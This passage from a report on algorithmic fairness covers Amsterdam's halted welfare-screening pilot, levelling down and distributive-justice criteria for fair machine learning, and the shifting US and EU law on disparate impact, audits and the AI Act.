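In mid-2023, the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

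One likely reason for the extra flags is that more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. This does not explain the reversal, but chance could account for some of it. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women equally. Neither published account gives a margin of error.

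In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months for testing. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

The decision put caseworkers back in charge of screening, and the city had measured their bias but not corrected it. Amsterdam had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

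## Can closing a gap leave people worse off?

Suppose a system gives one group an average benefit of 60 and another 40, and a revised version gives both 38. The revision closes the gap but leaves both groups worse off on average. Amsterdam's aim of wrongly flagging the same share of each group would have allowed a similar change, because the city could have met it by wrongly flagging more people.

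Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that standard methods of enforcing fairness metrics encourage it. Any two equal rates, high or low, satisfy a rule that the rates must match. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies the rule.

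### Why accuracy favours meeting in the middle

Mittelstadt and colleagues use the example of a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 patients of each race will develop cancer, and the system identifies 80 of the white patients and 60 of the Black patients. Suppose also that raising or lowering the number identified in either group by d adds d²/20 errors overall, counting missed cancers and false alarms alike. Small changes add few errors because they affect the patients whose predictions were least certain.

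| | White patients' cancers found | Black patients' cancers found | Added false alarms | Added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 80 | 60 | – | – |
| Both groups move to 70 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Black patients rise to 80 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Black patients rise to 70 | 80 | 70 | 15 | 5 |

A developer who wants equal rates and the fewest errors will move both groups to 70. That system finds no more cancers in total than the original, and 20 fewer than the one that finds 80 in each group. The last row shows that Black patients could have had the same improvement without the white patients' losses.

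Mittelstadt and colleagues tested whether real tools behave this way by running the introductory code for Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on US census data. For each of the three metrics they enforced, the code closed the gap between men and women by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. A method from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit did the same.

They propose minimum rate constraints instead, which require every group to reach at least a set rate but let the rates differ. In the census data, these constraints raised women's selection rate as much as demographic parity did, but left men's unchanged and lost less accuracy.

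These tests are milder than the example of 60 and 40, because one sex gained while the other lost. The census task also predicts only who has a high income, so nobody receives anything. Zietlow and others, cited by Mittelstadt and colleagues, found stronger evidence in computer vision, where most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group. Developers may not notice such losses if they report only the size of the gap.

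Minimum rates do not remove the need for trade-offs. If a hospital can scan only a fixed number of people, finding more cancers in one group may mean finding fewer in the other, a redistribution that benefits the first group at the second's expense.

### Can equality justify the loss?

Some philosophers accept that an outcome can be better even if it is better for nobody, though many people find this hard to understand. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, note that G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin defend equality as the best account of justice even when it requires levelling down. Both would weigh justice against other values, so they could call an outcome of 38 and 38 more just than one of 60 and 40 and still reject the equal outcome.

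Another defence appeals to equal standing. When opponents sued to stop Benton County, Oregon, from extending marriage to same-sex couples, the county suspended marriage licences for everyone until the state's law was settled. Same-sex couples gained no licences, but many gay and lesbian residents saw the decision as recognising their equal status. Jackson, Mississippi, by contrast, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents share them. A table of benefits would show zero for both groups in both places, even though Benton County's decision affirmed people's equality and Jackson's denied it.

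Levelling down can therefore make sense as a protest or a temporary measure. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer might deliberately worsen a model for the group it serves best, to stop a company from using it until it works for everyone. But when a training procedure lowers one group's rate because that reduces accuracy the least, the change is not a protest. The defence is especially weak in cancer screening, since missing more white patients' cancers does not improve Black patients' standing.

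### Four rules applied to the same outcomes

Political philosophers have proposed several alternatives to equality, and Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, turn them into fairness criteria. Let L be the average benefit of the worse-off group and H that of the better-off group. The rules are:

- smallest gap (egalitarianism): minimise H − L;
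- best outcome for the worst-off (maximin): maximise L;
- extra weight for the worse-off (prioritarianism): maximise k × L + H, where k is greater than 1;
- enough for everyone (sufficientarianism): require L ≥ t, where t is the minimum acceptable benefit.

The table applies them to four systems, with k set at 2 and t at 40.

| | H | L | Gap (H − L) | Weighted total (2L + H) | Enough for both groups? |
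|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 140 | Yes |
| System 2 | 38 | 38 | 0 | 114 | No |
| System 3 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 140 | Yes |
| System 4 | 70 | 42 | 28 | 154 | Yes |

The smallest-gap rule selects System 2, maximin selects System 3, and the weighted total selects System 4. The sufficiency rule rules out System 2 but does not rank the others. Only the smallest-gap rule ranks System 2 above System 1.

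The result also depends on k and t. If k is above about 6.7, the weighted total favours System 3, and maximin is the limit as k goes to infinity. If t is 44, only System 3 provides enough.

Sufficiency is most persuasive when falling short is disastrous. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi borrow an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive and only 40 units exist. If the medicine were divided equally, each person would get four units and all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

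Someone must also decide what counts as a benefit and whose claims are equal. Baumann and colleagues show that choosing one of the familiar metrics implicitly answers both questions. Under demographic parity, every favourable decision counts as equally valuable and everyone has the same claim to one. Under equal opportunity, the only people with a claim are those who have the outcome the decision-maker wants, such as those who would repay a loan.

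### Inequality within groups

A rule applied only to group averages or only to individuals can miss inequality at the other level. In an example from Hertweck and colleagues, the three members of one group earn €10, €30 and €50 an hour, and those of a marginalised group earn €20, €40 and €60. In a second distribution, the marginalised group earns €10, €20 and €30, and the other group earns €40, €50 and €60. The lowest wage is €10 in both, so maximin applied to individuals rates the two distributions equally.

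A bank that decided every loan by coin toss would approve two large groups at nearly equal rates, but it would refuse about half of the people able to repay. Hertweck and colleagues therefore want designers to check how benefits are distributed among individuals and whether departures from the ideal fall more heavily on one group.

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, offer a way to study both kinds of inequality. They give each person a welfare weight, ω, which is the amount by which a chosen measure of social welfare rises when that person gains a little. If a new policy changes a person's chance of a favourable decision by a small amount d, and the decision changes that person's income by g, the effect on welfare is approximately the average of

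ω × g × d

over everyone. The choice of measure determines the weights. If the measure is average income, everyone has a weight of 1. If it is the average of 2√Y, where Y is income, the weight is 1/√Y, so a dollar for someone who earns $10,000 counts twice as much as a dollar for someone who earns $40,000.

If the only aim is to close the income gap between two equally large groups, each member of the worse-off group has a weight of 2 and each member of the better-off group has a weight of −2. Rich and poor members of the same group then count equally. Because the better-off group's weight is negative, taking a dollar from that group counts as much as giving one to the worse-off group, so levelling down looks like progress.

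Kasy and Abebe also ask who chooses an algorithm's objective. Metrics like predictive parity measure people by the outcome the decision-maker cares about, such as productivity. An employer who predicted that outcome perfectly and hired only to maximise profit would satisfy these metrics, no matter how unequal the resulting incomes were.

An auditor can work backwards from an employer's decisions to the welfare weights they imply, which show whose interests the decisions favour. If an employer hires someone who gains $1,000 from the job instead of someone who would have gained $5,000, the choice maximises welfare only if the first person's weight is at least five times the second's. The employer need not have had any weights in mind. The auditor has to estimate what each decision is worth to each person, which is much harder than counting decisions.

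### When more loans lower credit scores

A favourable decision can also harm the person who receives it. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu and colleagues modelled lending in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. A loan raises a person's expected score only if

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

where p is the chance of repayment. If repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150, p must exceed two-thirds. The bank has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what it earns from a repaid loan, it will lend only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%.

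Suppose a disadvantaged group has 1,000 members, of whom 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 75% chance and 600 have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the safest applicants first.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in credit score |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +14.3 |
| 60% | +6.8 |
| 80% | −0.8 |

If demographic parity requires the bank to match another group's selection rate of 40%, the disadvantaged group benefits. If that rate is 60%, the disadvantaged group's average score still rises, but by less than it would without the constraint. At 80%, its average score falls. Liu and colleagues found that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on numbers like these.

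The model covers only one round of lending, and a credit score leaves out many of a loan's effects, such as letting someone buy a car to get to work. Later researchers have therefore looked at welfare more broadly. Kasy and Abebe describe work showing that stricter fairness criteria can leave both the advantaged and the disadvantaged group worse off. Baumann and colleagues let designers assign a separate value to each combination of decision and outcome, so a loan that ends in default can count as a harm.

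Another change is to estimate how a decision would affect each person instead of only predicting what will happen to them. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) describes two students with the same risk of leaving college, one because of poor grades and the other to run a start-up. Academic help would probably benefit only the first. He cites a 2025 overview by Liu and others, which covers methods for this kind of problem that combine machine learning with research on cause and effect.

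### Can a gap be closed at little cost?

Sometimes a gap can be closed without anyone losing much. A less discriminatory alternative is a policy that serves the decision-maker's purpose as well as the current policy does but has a smaller gap, and US law can penalise firms that refuse to adopt one. For algorithms, the idea relies on model multiplicity, the fact that many equally accurate models can treat individuals and groups differently.

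For example, the model used by the lender from the start of this report correctly classifies 1,520 of 2,000 applicants, or 76%, and group B's impact ratio is 0.6. Suppose another model approves 120 more people in group B, of whom 60 would repay and 60 would default. It corrects 60 errors and makes 60 new ones, so its accuracy is still 76%, but the impact ratio rises to 0.84.

Even with equal accuracy, the change can hurt both the lender and the borrowers. If each default costs the lender four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the additional loans lose money. They also lower the borrowers' average credit score if default removes 150 points and repayment adds 75. A better comparison would hold the lender's profit constant and check what happens to the borrowers.

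Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a good alternative cannot be identified from measured results alone. A rule that approved only the past applicants who repaid, plus every new applicant, would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new data, but it would be useless. Courts and firms therefore have to judge how a model is likely to perform on people who are not yet in the data.

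Laufer and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can find a lower-gap model in every case. They argue that this rarely matters in practice. In some of their tests on real data, randomly generated alternative models reduced the gap for new cases without performing worse on the decision-maker's objective.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for when a firm can stop retraining in search of a smaller gap. The firm states in advance what it costs to train another model and how much it values a reduction in the gap. It stops when the expected benefit of one more model falls below the cost. Since the firm cannot know that benefit exactly, the method calculates an upper limit on it that holds with high probability.

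On credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. The gains shrink because each new model is less likely to beat all the earlier ones. If the models' gaps are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that the 61st model has the smallest gap so far is 1 in 61, or 1.6%.

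The guarantee covers only repeated runs of the same training procedure. Better data or different features might reduce the gap further, and *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different families of models as well as variants within one family.

People who challenge a large model usually cannot afford to train a rival. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose estimating from small models what a large one could achieve. For each size of gap, they look for the lowest possible loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. Their formula has the form

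lowest loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + f(gap)

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of training examples, and f is a curve whose shape depends on three more constants. A challenger would:

1. train small models with different penalties on the gap;
2. find the lowest loss they achieve at each size of gap;
3. fit the seven constants to these results;
4. insert the N and D of the disputed model.

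If the disputed model has a higher loss than the formula gives for its gap, a less discriminatory model with the same resources should exist. According to the formula, more data and computing power lower the loss by the same amount at every gap. With C₃ and C₄ at 0.5, a common choice, quadrupling both N and D halves the two terms that depend on them. More data and computing power should therefore let a developer narrow the gap without raising the loss.

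Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough to fit the formula, but it has seven constants, so seven results would leave none to test the fit. They tried the formula only on artificial data, and they varied the size of the model but not the amount of data. The formula matched the results fairly well, though several sets of constants fitted about equally well. The method is a promising way to decide whether a fuller search is worthwhile, but it provides only weak evidence that a better model exists.

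### Critics of the distributional approach

All of these methods assume that the main problem is how an algorithm distributes benefits and errors. Narayanan calls this a category error because he sees fairness as a property of the whole organisation that makes the decisions. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within the same county, both groups saw similar increases in release, and no test of the scores alone would have predicted the overall gap.

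The best reply is that the Kentucky finding is itself a comparison between groups. It is a reason to keep measuring, and to measure what happens to people once a system is in use, as the study of US tax audits did. Narayanan accepts that metrics can serve as warnings and that public scrutiny of bias has sometimes worked. Amazon, for example, abandoned a résumé screener that was biased against women.

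This reply does not answer his other objection, that a practice can be wrong without any gap. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if it had shown no racial disparity, since it would still have helped courts detain people for crimes they had not committed. He cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson in which people were asked to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. From the answers, Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention, which comparing error rates between groups could not have shown.

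For relational egalitarians, such as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, equality means treating one another as equal citizens, without domination or contempt. Narayanan's criticism of automated hiring fits this view. Employers use automated games and one-way video interviews mostly for low-paid work, such as retail and call-centre jobs, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who design these tools. He argues that it is demeaning to make people perform for a machine to get a job, even if every group passes at the same rate.

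Defenders of distributional measures can reply that people's standing depends partly on what they have. Someone whom every bank and employer turns away will find it hard to live as an equal, and relational egalitarians themselves object to material inequality when it has this effect. Auditors can also count some forms of disrespect, such as how many low-paid and high-paid applicants have to play the games, but an employer could not determine from those counts whether it should make anyone play them.

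## Which of these harms does the law recognise?

US discrimination law offers no remedy to an applicant who finds it demeaning to play games for a machine, unless the games disadvantage people by race, sex or another protected attribute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on workplace discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other federal statutes cover age and disability, but none covers income.

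An employer can violate Title VII by treating people differently because of a protected attribute, which is called disparate treatment. Under the theory of disparate impact, an employer can also violate it unintentionally, through a neutral practice that has unequal and unjustified effects. Most complaints about algorithms depend on this second theory, since few designers set out to disadvantage anyone.

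### From Griggs to a three-step test

The Supreme Court adopted the disparate-impact theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, recounts that Duke Power required workers to have finished high school or passed a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

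In 1989 the Court made such claims harder to win. The plaintiffs in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* had shown that a salmon company's cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and its other workers mostly white. The Court said that these figures were not enough and that plaintiffs had to identify the practice that caused the gap. It also made them carry the burden of persuasion on whether the practice had a business justification. Congress reversed the rule about that burden in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII. A case now has three steps:

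1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

Suppose Black applicants challenged the hiring tool that passed 20% of them and 50% of white applicants for a finance job. The pass rates would probably be enough for the first step. The employer would then need evidence that the tool's scores were related to success in finance. If it had that evidence, the applicants would have to find a better model, usually without access to the employer's data.

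A particular practice can be hard to identify when software and people share a decision. In Barcelona, for example, nobody recorded which filters the analysts used. The 1991 Act allows US plaintiffs to challenge a whole process as one practice if they show that its parts can't be separated for analysis.

Under Title VII, equal results at the end of a selection process do not excuse an unequal step within it. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court let the Black candidates who had failed the test sue, because Title VII protects individuals and the test had shut them out. By the same reasoning, equal overall pass rates across a vendor's jobs should not excuse a large gap in one job.

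The law is less clear about subgroups. Some courts have moved away from the trial judge's reasoning in the General Motors case. In 1980, for instance, a federal appeals court held in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* that discrimination against Black women can exist even when an employer treats Black men and white women fairly. But federal agencies told employers in 1979 that they did not have to compare subgroups, reasoning that a procedure with no adverse impact on any race or either sex was unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup. That assumption is unsafe, because the employer who selected 20% of Black women and 60% of white women still had equal selection rates for each race and each sex.

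Title VII also limits how an employer can close a gap between groups. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. An employer therefore can't correct a hiring test with the method of Hardt and colleagues, which sets a separate cut-off for each group.

### The four-fifths rule in court

A panel of 32 professionals proposed the four-fifths rule to California's employment commission in 1971, and federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The rule does not appear in Title VII. The guidelines let agencies count a smaller gap as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and disregard a larger one if it is based on very few people.

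Suppose an employer selects 50% of 10,000 white applicants and 45% of 10,000 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.9, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the z statistic is about 7, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. A court could still find a disparate impact. An employer that fails the rule can still win by justifying its practice at the second step. Galdón-Clavell follows Watkins and Chen (2024) in treating 0.8 as a benchmark rather than a legal determination.

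### What the federal government has changed

In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact claims and to remove the theory from their regulations (Executive Order 14281). According to the order, as quoted by the Justice Department, the theory creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination when groups have different outcomes. In December 2025, the department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money. These rules apply to organisations the department funds, such as police forces.

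The EEOC, which enforces Title VII, then asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether disparate-impact liability under Title VII was constitutional. On 9 June 2026 the office answered that such liability was unconstitutional as the EEOC had interpreted it, including in the Uniform Guidelines.

Several withdrawals followed. On 30 June the EEOC rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). On 6 July it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal government's personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules, effective 31 July. On 28 October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, with immediate effect.

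The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes two planned changes to the Uniform Guidelines. The EEOC planned to withdraw its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, and had not opened the withdrawal to public comment. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records that allow selection rates to be compared by race, sex and ethnicity. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency had sent a withdrawal to the White House for review by October. No final rule had appeared by early December.

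In November 2025 the consumer finance regulator set out to remove disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and in January 2026 the housing department moved to withdraw its own disparate-impact rule. The change matters more for lending. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows disparate-impact claims, so the regulator's rules have carried more weight there. For housing, the Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows these claims, and an agency can't undo that ruling.

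### The constitutional argument

The Office of Legal Counsel starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which the Supreme Court has interpreted as banning deliberate discrimination by the government, but not unequal results alone. The government can't order employers to make decisions by race, and the office argues that the government can't pressure them into doing so either. If an employer risks a lawsuit whenever results differ, it has a reason to choose people or tests with race in mind. The office adds that nearly every job requirement or hiring process affects some group more than another.

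Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. Fearing a disparate-impact lawsuit, the city discarded the results and denied promotions to people who had earned them. The Supreme Court held that the city had itself violated Title VII, because it lacked a "strong basis in evidence" to believe it would be liable. The Court did not decide whether Title VII's disparate-impact rule is constitutional.

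The office would keep disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent, with three limits:

- Employers would only have to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Courts would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job related.
- Plaintiffs would have to prove that the particular practice caused the gap, and plead facts that support this from the start.
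- Plaintiffs would have to prove that an alternative works equally well, including on cost. If that was reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

For an algorithm, the first limit would matter most. The Uniform Guidelines call for a validation study when an employer's tool has an adverse impact. The study might show that scores correlate with job performance. The office counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study of that type and objects that typical employers can't understand the requirements. Under the office's test, an employer could probably defend a model by explaining why the trait it measures seems useful, so a plausible proxy target could pass even if it didn't predict performance.

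The pymetrics data lend some support to each side. The company adjusted every model to keep selection rates close, and the office objects to decisions made with racial results in mind. But most of the tested positions had no adverse impact on any racial group, so the data hardly suggest that every selection method fails. More positions might have failed without the adjustment, however. The Court in *Ricci* also distinguished discarding people's results from considering, before a test takes place, how to design it fairly for everyone. An employer that compares several models before using any of them is closer to the permitted case.

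The office's reading of business necessity is harder to reconcile with the statute. In the 1991 Act, Congress said it was restoring the meaning that business necessity had before *Wards Cove*, and it placed the burden of proof on employers. A presumption that tests are job related shifts much of that burden back to plaintiffs. The office's emphasis on intent is also hard to square with *Griggs*, where the Court ruled against Duke Power despite a finding of no discriminatory intent. The office replies that this finding was doubtful, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

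Its best support is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a voting-rights statute that prohibits discriminatory results as covering only cases where the evidence supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Court could read Title VII the same way but has not. Unlike the voting-rights statute, Title VII sets out a defence and burdens of proof in detail.

### The states' answer

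In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states replied with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that presidents and agencies can't use orders, rules or memoranda to rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that disparate impact is a long-standing and constitutional tool. Both sides think disparate impact can expose disguised intent, but the attorneys general also want it to reach unconscious prejudice and unjustified barriers that nobody intended. They recommend that organisations collect data to check whether their practices are fair, while the EEOC has proposed to stop collecting workforce data from employers.

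The states are right about the status of federal law. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion did not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. Withdrawing the guidelines would not end those claims either, but it would remove the standard method by which employers prove business necessity. Courts might still use the same principles, and an employer that destroyed its validation records could have no defence. Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell.

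The attorneys general have a more limited advantage on the constitutional question. Precedent currently supports them, but the Supreme Court has warned that disparate-impact liability without adequate safeguards would raise serious constitutional questions.

The loss of federal enforcement may matter more for hiring algorithms than for older hiring methods, because an agency can demand records that rejected applicants never see.

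### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to publish figures that applicants could not otherwise obtain. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool every year and must post a summary of the results. The audit must give impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so it would include the ratio of 0.33 for Black women that does not appear when race and sex are compared separately.

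The law has large gaps. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool, although someone might sue under another law. It does not cover age or disability. Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which can remove the smallest subgroups. For tools that produce scores, the audit compares the shares of each group that score above the median, so if the employer interviews only the top 5%, the audit may miss a large difference between groups at that cut-off.

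An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from a vendor's other clients, provided the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose ten employers use one tool, each with 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants, and the tool selects 50% of white applicants everywhere. At nine employers it selects 47.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.95. At the tenth it selects 25%, a ratio of 0.5. The pooled selection rate for Black applicants is 45.25%, so all ten can publish a ratio of about 0.91. The audit covers only the tool, as Galdón-Clavell points out, so it also misses gaps that arise when recruiters choose search terms or draw up a shortlist.

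In 2024, Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found posted audits for about 5%. Galdón-Clavell describes this group as 5% of covered employers, but outsiders can't tell how many of the 391 the law covered, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to apply. A missing audit could mean that an employer broke the law or that it concluded the law did not apply.

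Galdón-Clavell also cites the finding that 96% of published audits reported passing ratios. This is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law does not cover it. Gerchick and colleagues later analysed a larger set of 116 audits. Their warnings about pooled data and "discrimination-hacking" apply to those audits too, because collecting more published results does not correct for the data that employers left out.

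### Suing the vendor

A lawsuit against the software company Workday tests whether applicants can hold a vendor responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's software and that all of them rejected him. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed a discrimination case against Workday to proceed on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent by screening applicants for them. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide collective action on the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software had discriminated.

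The government's constitutional argument applies less strongly to the age claim than to a race claim. Courts do not apply strict scrutiny to age classifications as they do to racial ones, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded the age-discrimination statute from its opinion. But two federal appeals courts, neither with authority over California, have held that this statute protects only existing employees from disparate impact, so applicants could still lose on that point.

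Mobley's case comes closer than most to the harm of systemic rejection, because it concerns one company's influence over applications to many employers. But Mobley still has to show that the software disadvantages a protected group. If every model rejects someone because of an arbitrary quirk, with no pattern by age, race, sex or disability, that person has no discrimination claim.

California regulations in force since October 2025 clarify how the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated decision systems. Vendors can count as employers' agents, employers must keep relevant records for four years, and a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and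 then reconsidered its terms, so it has been a less stable model for other states than California's regulations.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law's counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Galdón-Clavell notes that neither EU nor Spanish law has a numerical threshold like 0.8. Courts are therefore free to consider the setting, but developers have no number to aim for.

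The test could apply to the use of a proxy target, since a model that predicts the wrong thing may not be an appropriate means to its aim. The test's scope varies by characteristic. EU equality directives cover race and sex at work and in access to goods and services, but age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only at work. They do not list income or migration status as protected characteristics.

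Claims based on a combination of characteristics have weak legal support. David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension. The pension scheme required members to have married or entered a civil partnership before they turned 60. Parris turned 60 in 2006, and Irish law did not recognise same-sex civil partnerships until 2011, so he could never have met the condition.

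In *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice found no discrimination based on sexual orientation or age. It then held that a combination of two grounds can't amount to discrimination if neither does so alone. The court's adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had recommended the opposite conclusion.

The ruling would cause the most trouble in a case like the four-cell table, where comparing by sex alone or by race alone shows no gap. If only Black women had a lower selection rate, the ruling would do less harm, because a plaintiff might use the resulting gap by sex or by race to prove discrimination on one ground. The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency recognises discrimination based on sex combined with other grounds, but it concerns equal pay.

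People can sometimes challenge a system without proving a group disparity. In 2020 a court in The Hague found the Dutch government's welfare-fraud system SyRI unlawful under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. This privacy argument is closer than a comparison of groups to the objection of Amsterdam's Participation Council, which opposed profiling welfare applicants regardless of the error rates.

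### The AI Act

The EU AI Act adds duties for companies that supply or use certain systems. It classifies many systems used in hiring, credit, education, policing and public benefits as high-risk. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, meet accuracy standards, allow for human oversight and monitor performance after release. They must also document their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which could expose a proxy target before anyone relies on it.

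The Act does not set a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups. A supplier could examine race and sex separately, find no disparity and miss a disadvantaged subgroup defined by both. It could also monitor a tool's overall performance across its clients and miss the one employer where the tool performs badly. The duties apply to each system separately, so nobody has to check whether the same person gets a bad result from every system.

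The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to Galdón-Clavell, changes agreed in May 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. Existing equality law continues to apply in the meantime.

Courts have decided few cases about algorithms, so several entries in the following table are predictions of how they would apply general rules.

| | Subgroup gaps | Pooled gaps | Systemic rejection | Proxy targets | Worse service |
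|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII, under existing precedent | Probably, but few rulings on disparate impact | Yes, plaintiffs can challenge one job or stage | Only if a protected group loses out, perhaps through a claim against the vendor | Yes, the employer must show that the practice is job related | Only if it affects hiring or work |
| Title VII, as the Office of Legal Counsel reads it | Only with strong signs of intent | Only with strong signs of intent | Only with strong signs of intent against a protected group | Only if the target has no plausible link to the job | Only if it affects hiring or work, with strong signs of intent |
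| Local Law 144 | Published for race and sex, except very small groups | No, employers may pool data | No | No | No |
| EU equality law | Weak, unless one ground alone shows discrimination | Yes, claimants can challenge a particular rule or practice | Only if a protected group loses out | Yes, if the model is not an appropriate means to its aim | Yes for race and sex, less for other grounds |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Partly, through bias checks with no set metric | Partly, through risk management and monitoring | No specific duty | Partly, through duties to document data and assumptions | Partly, through accuracy duties for high-risk systems |
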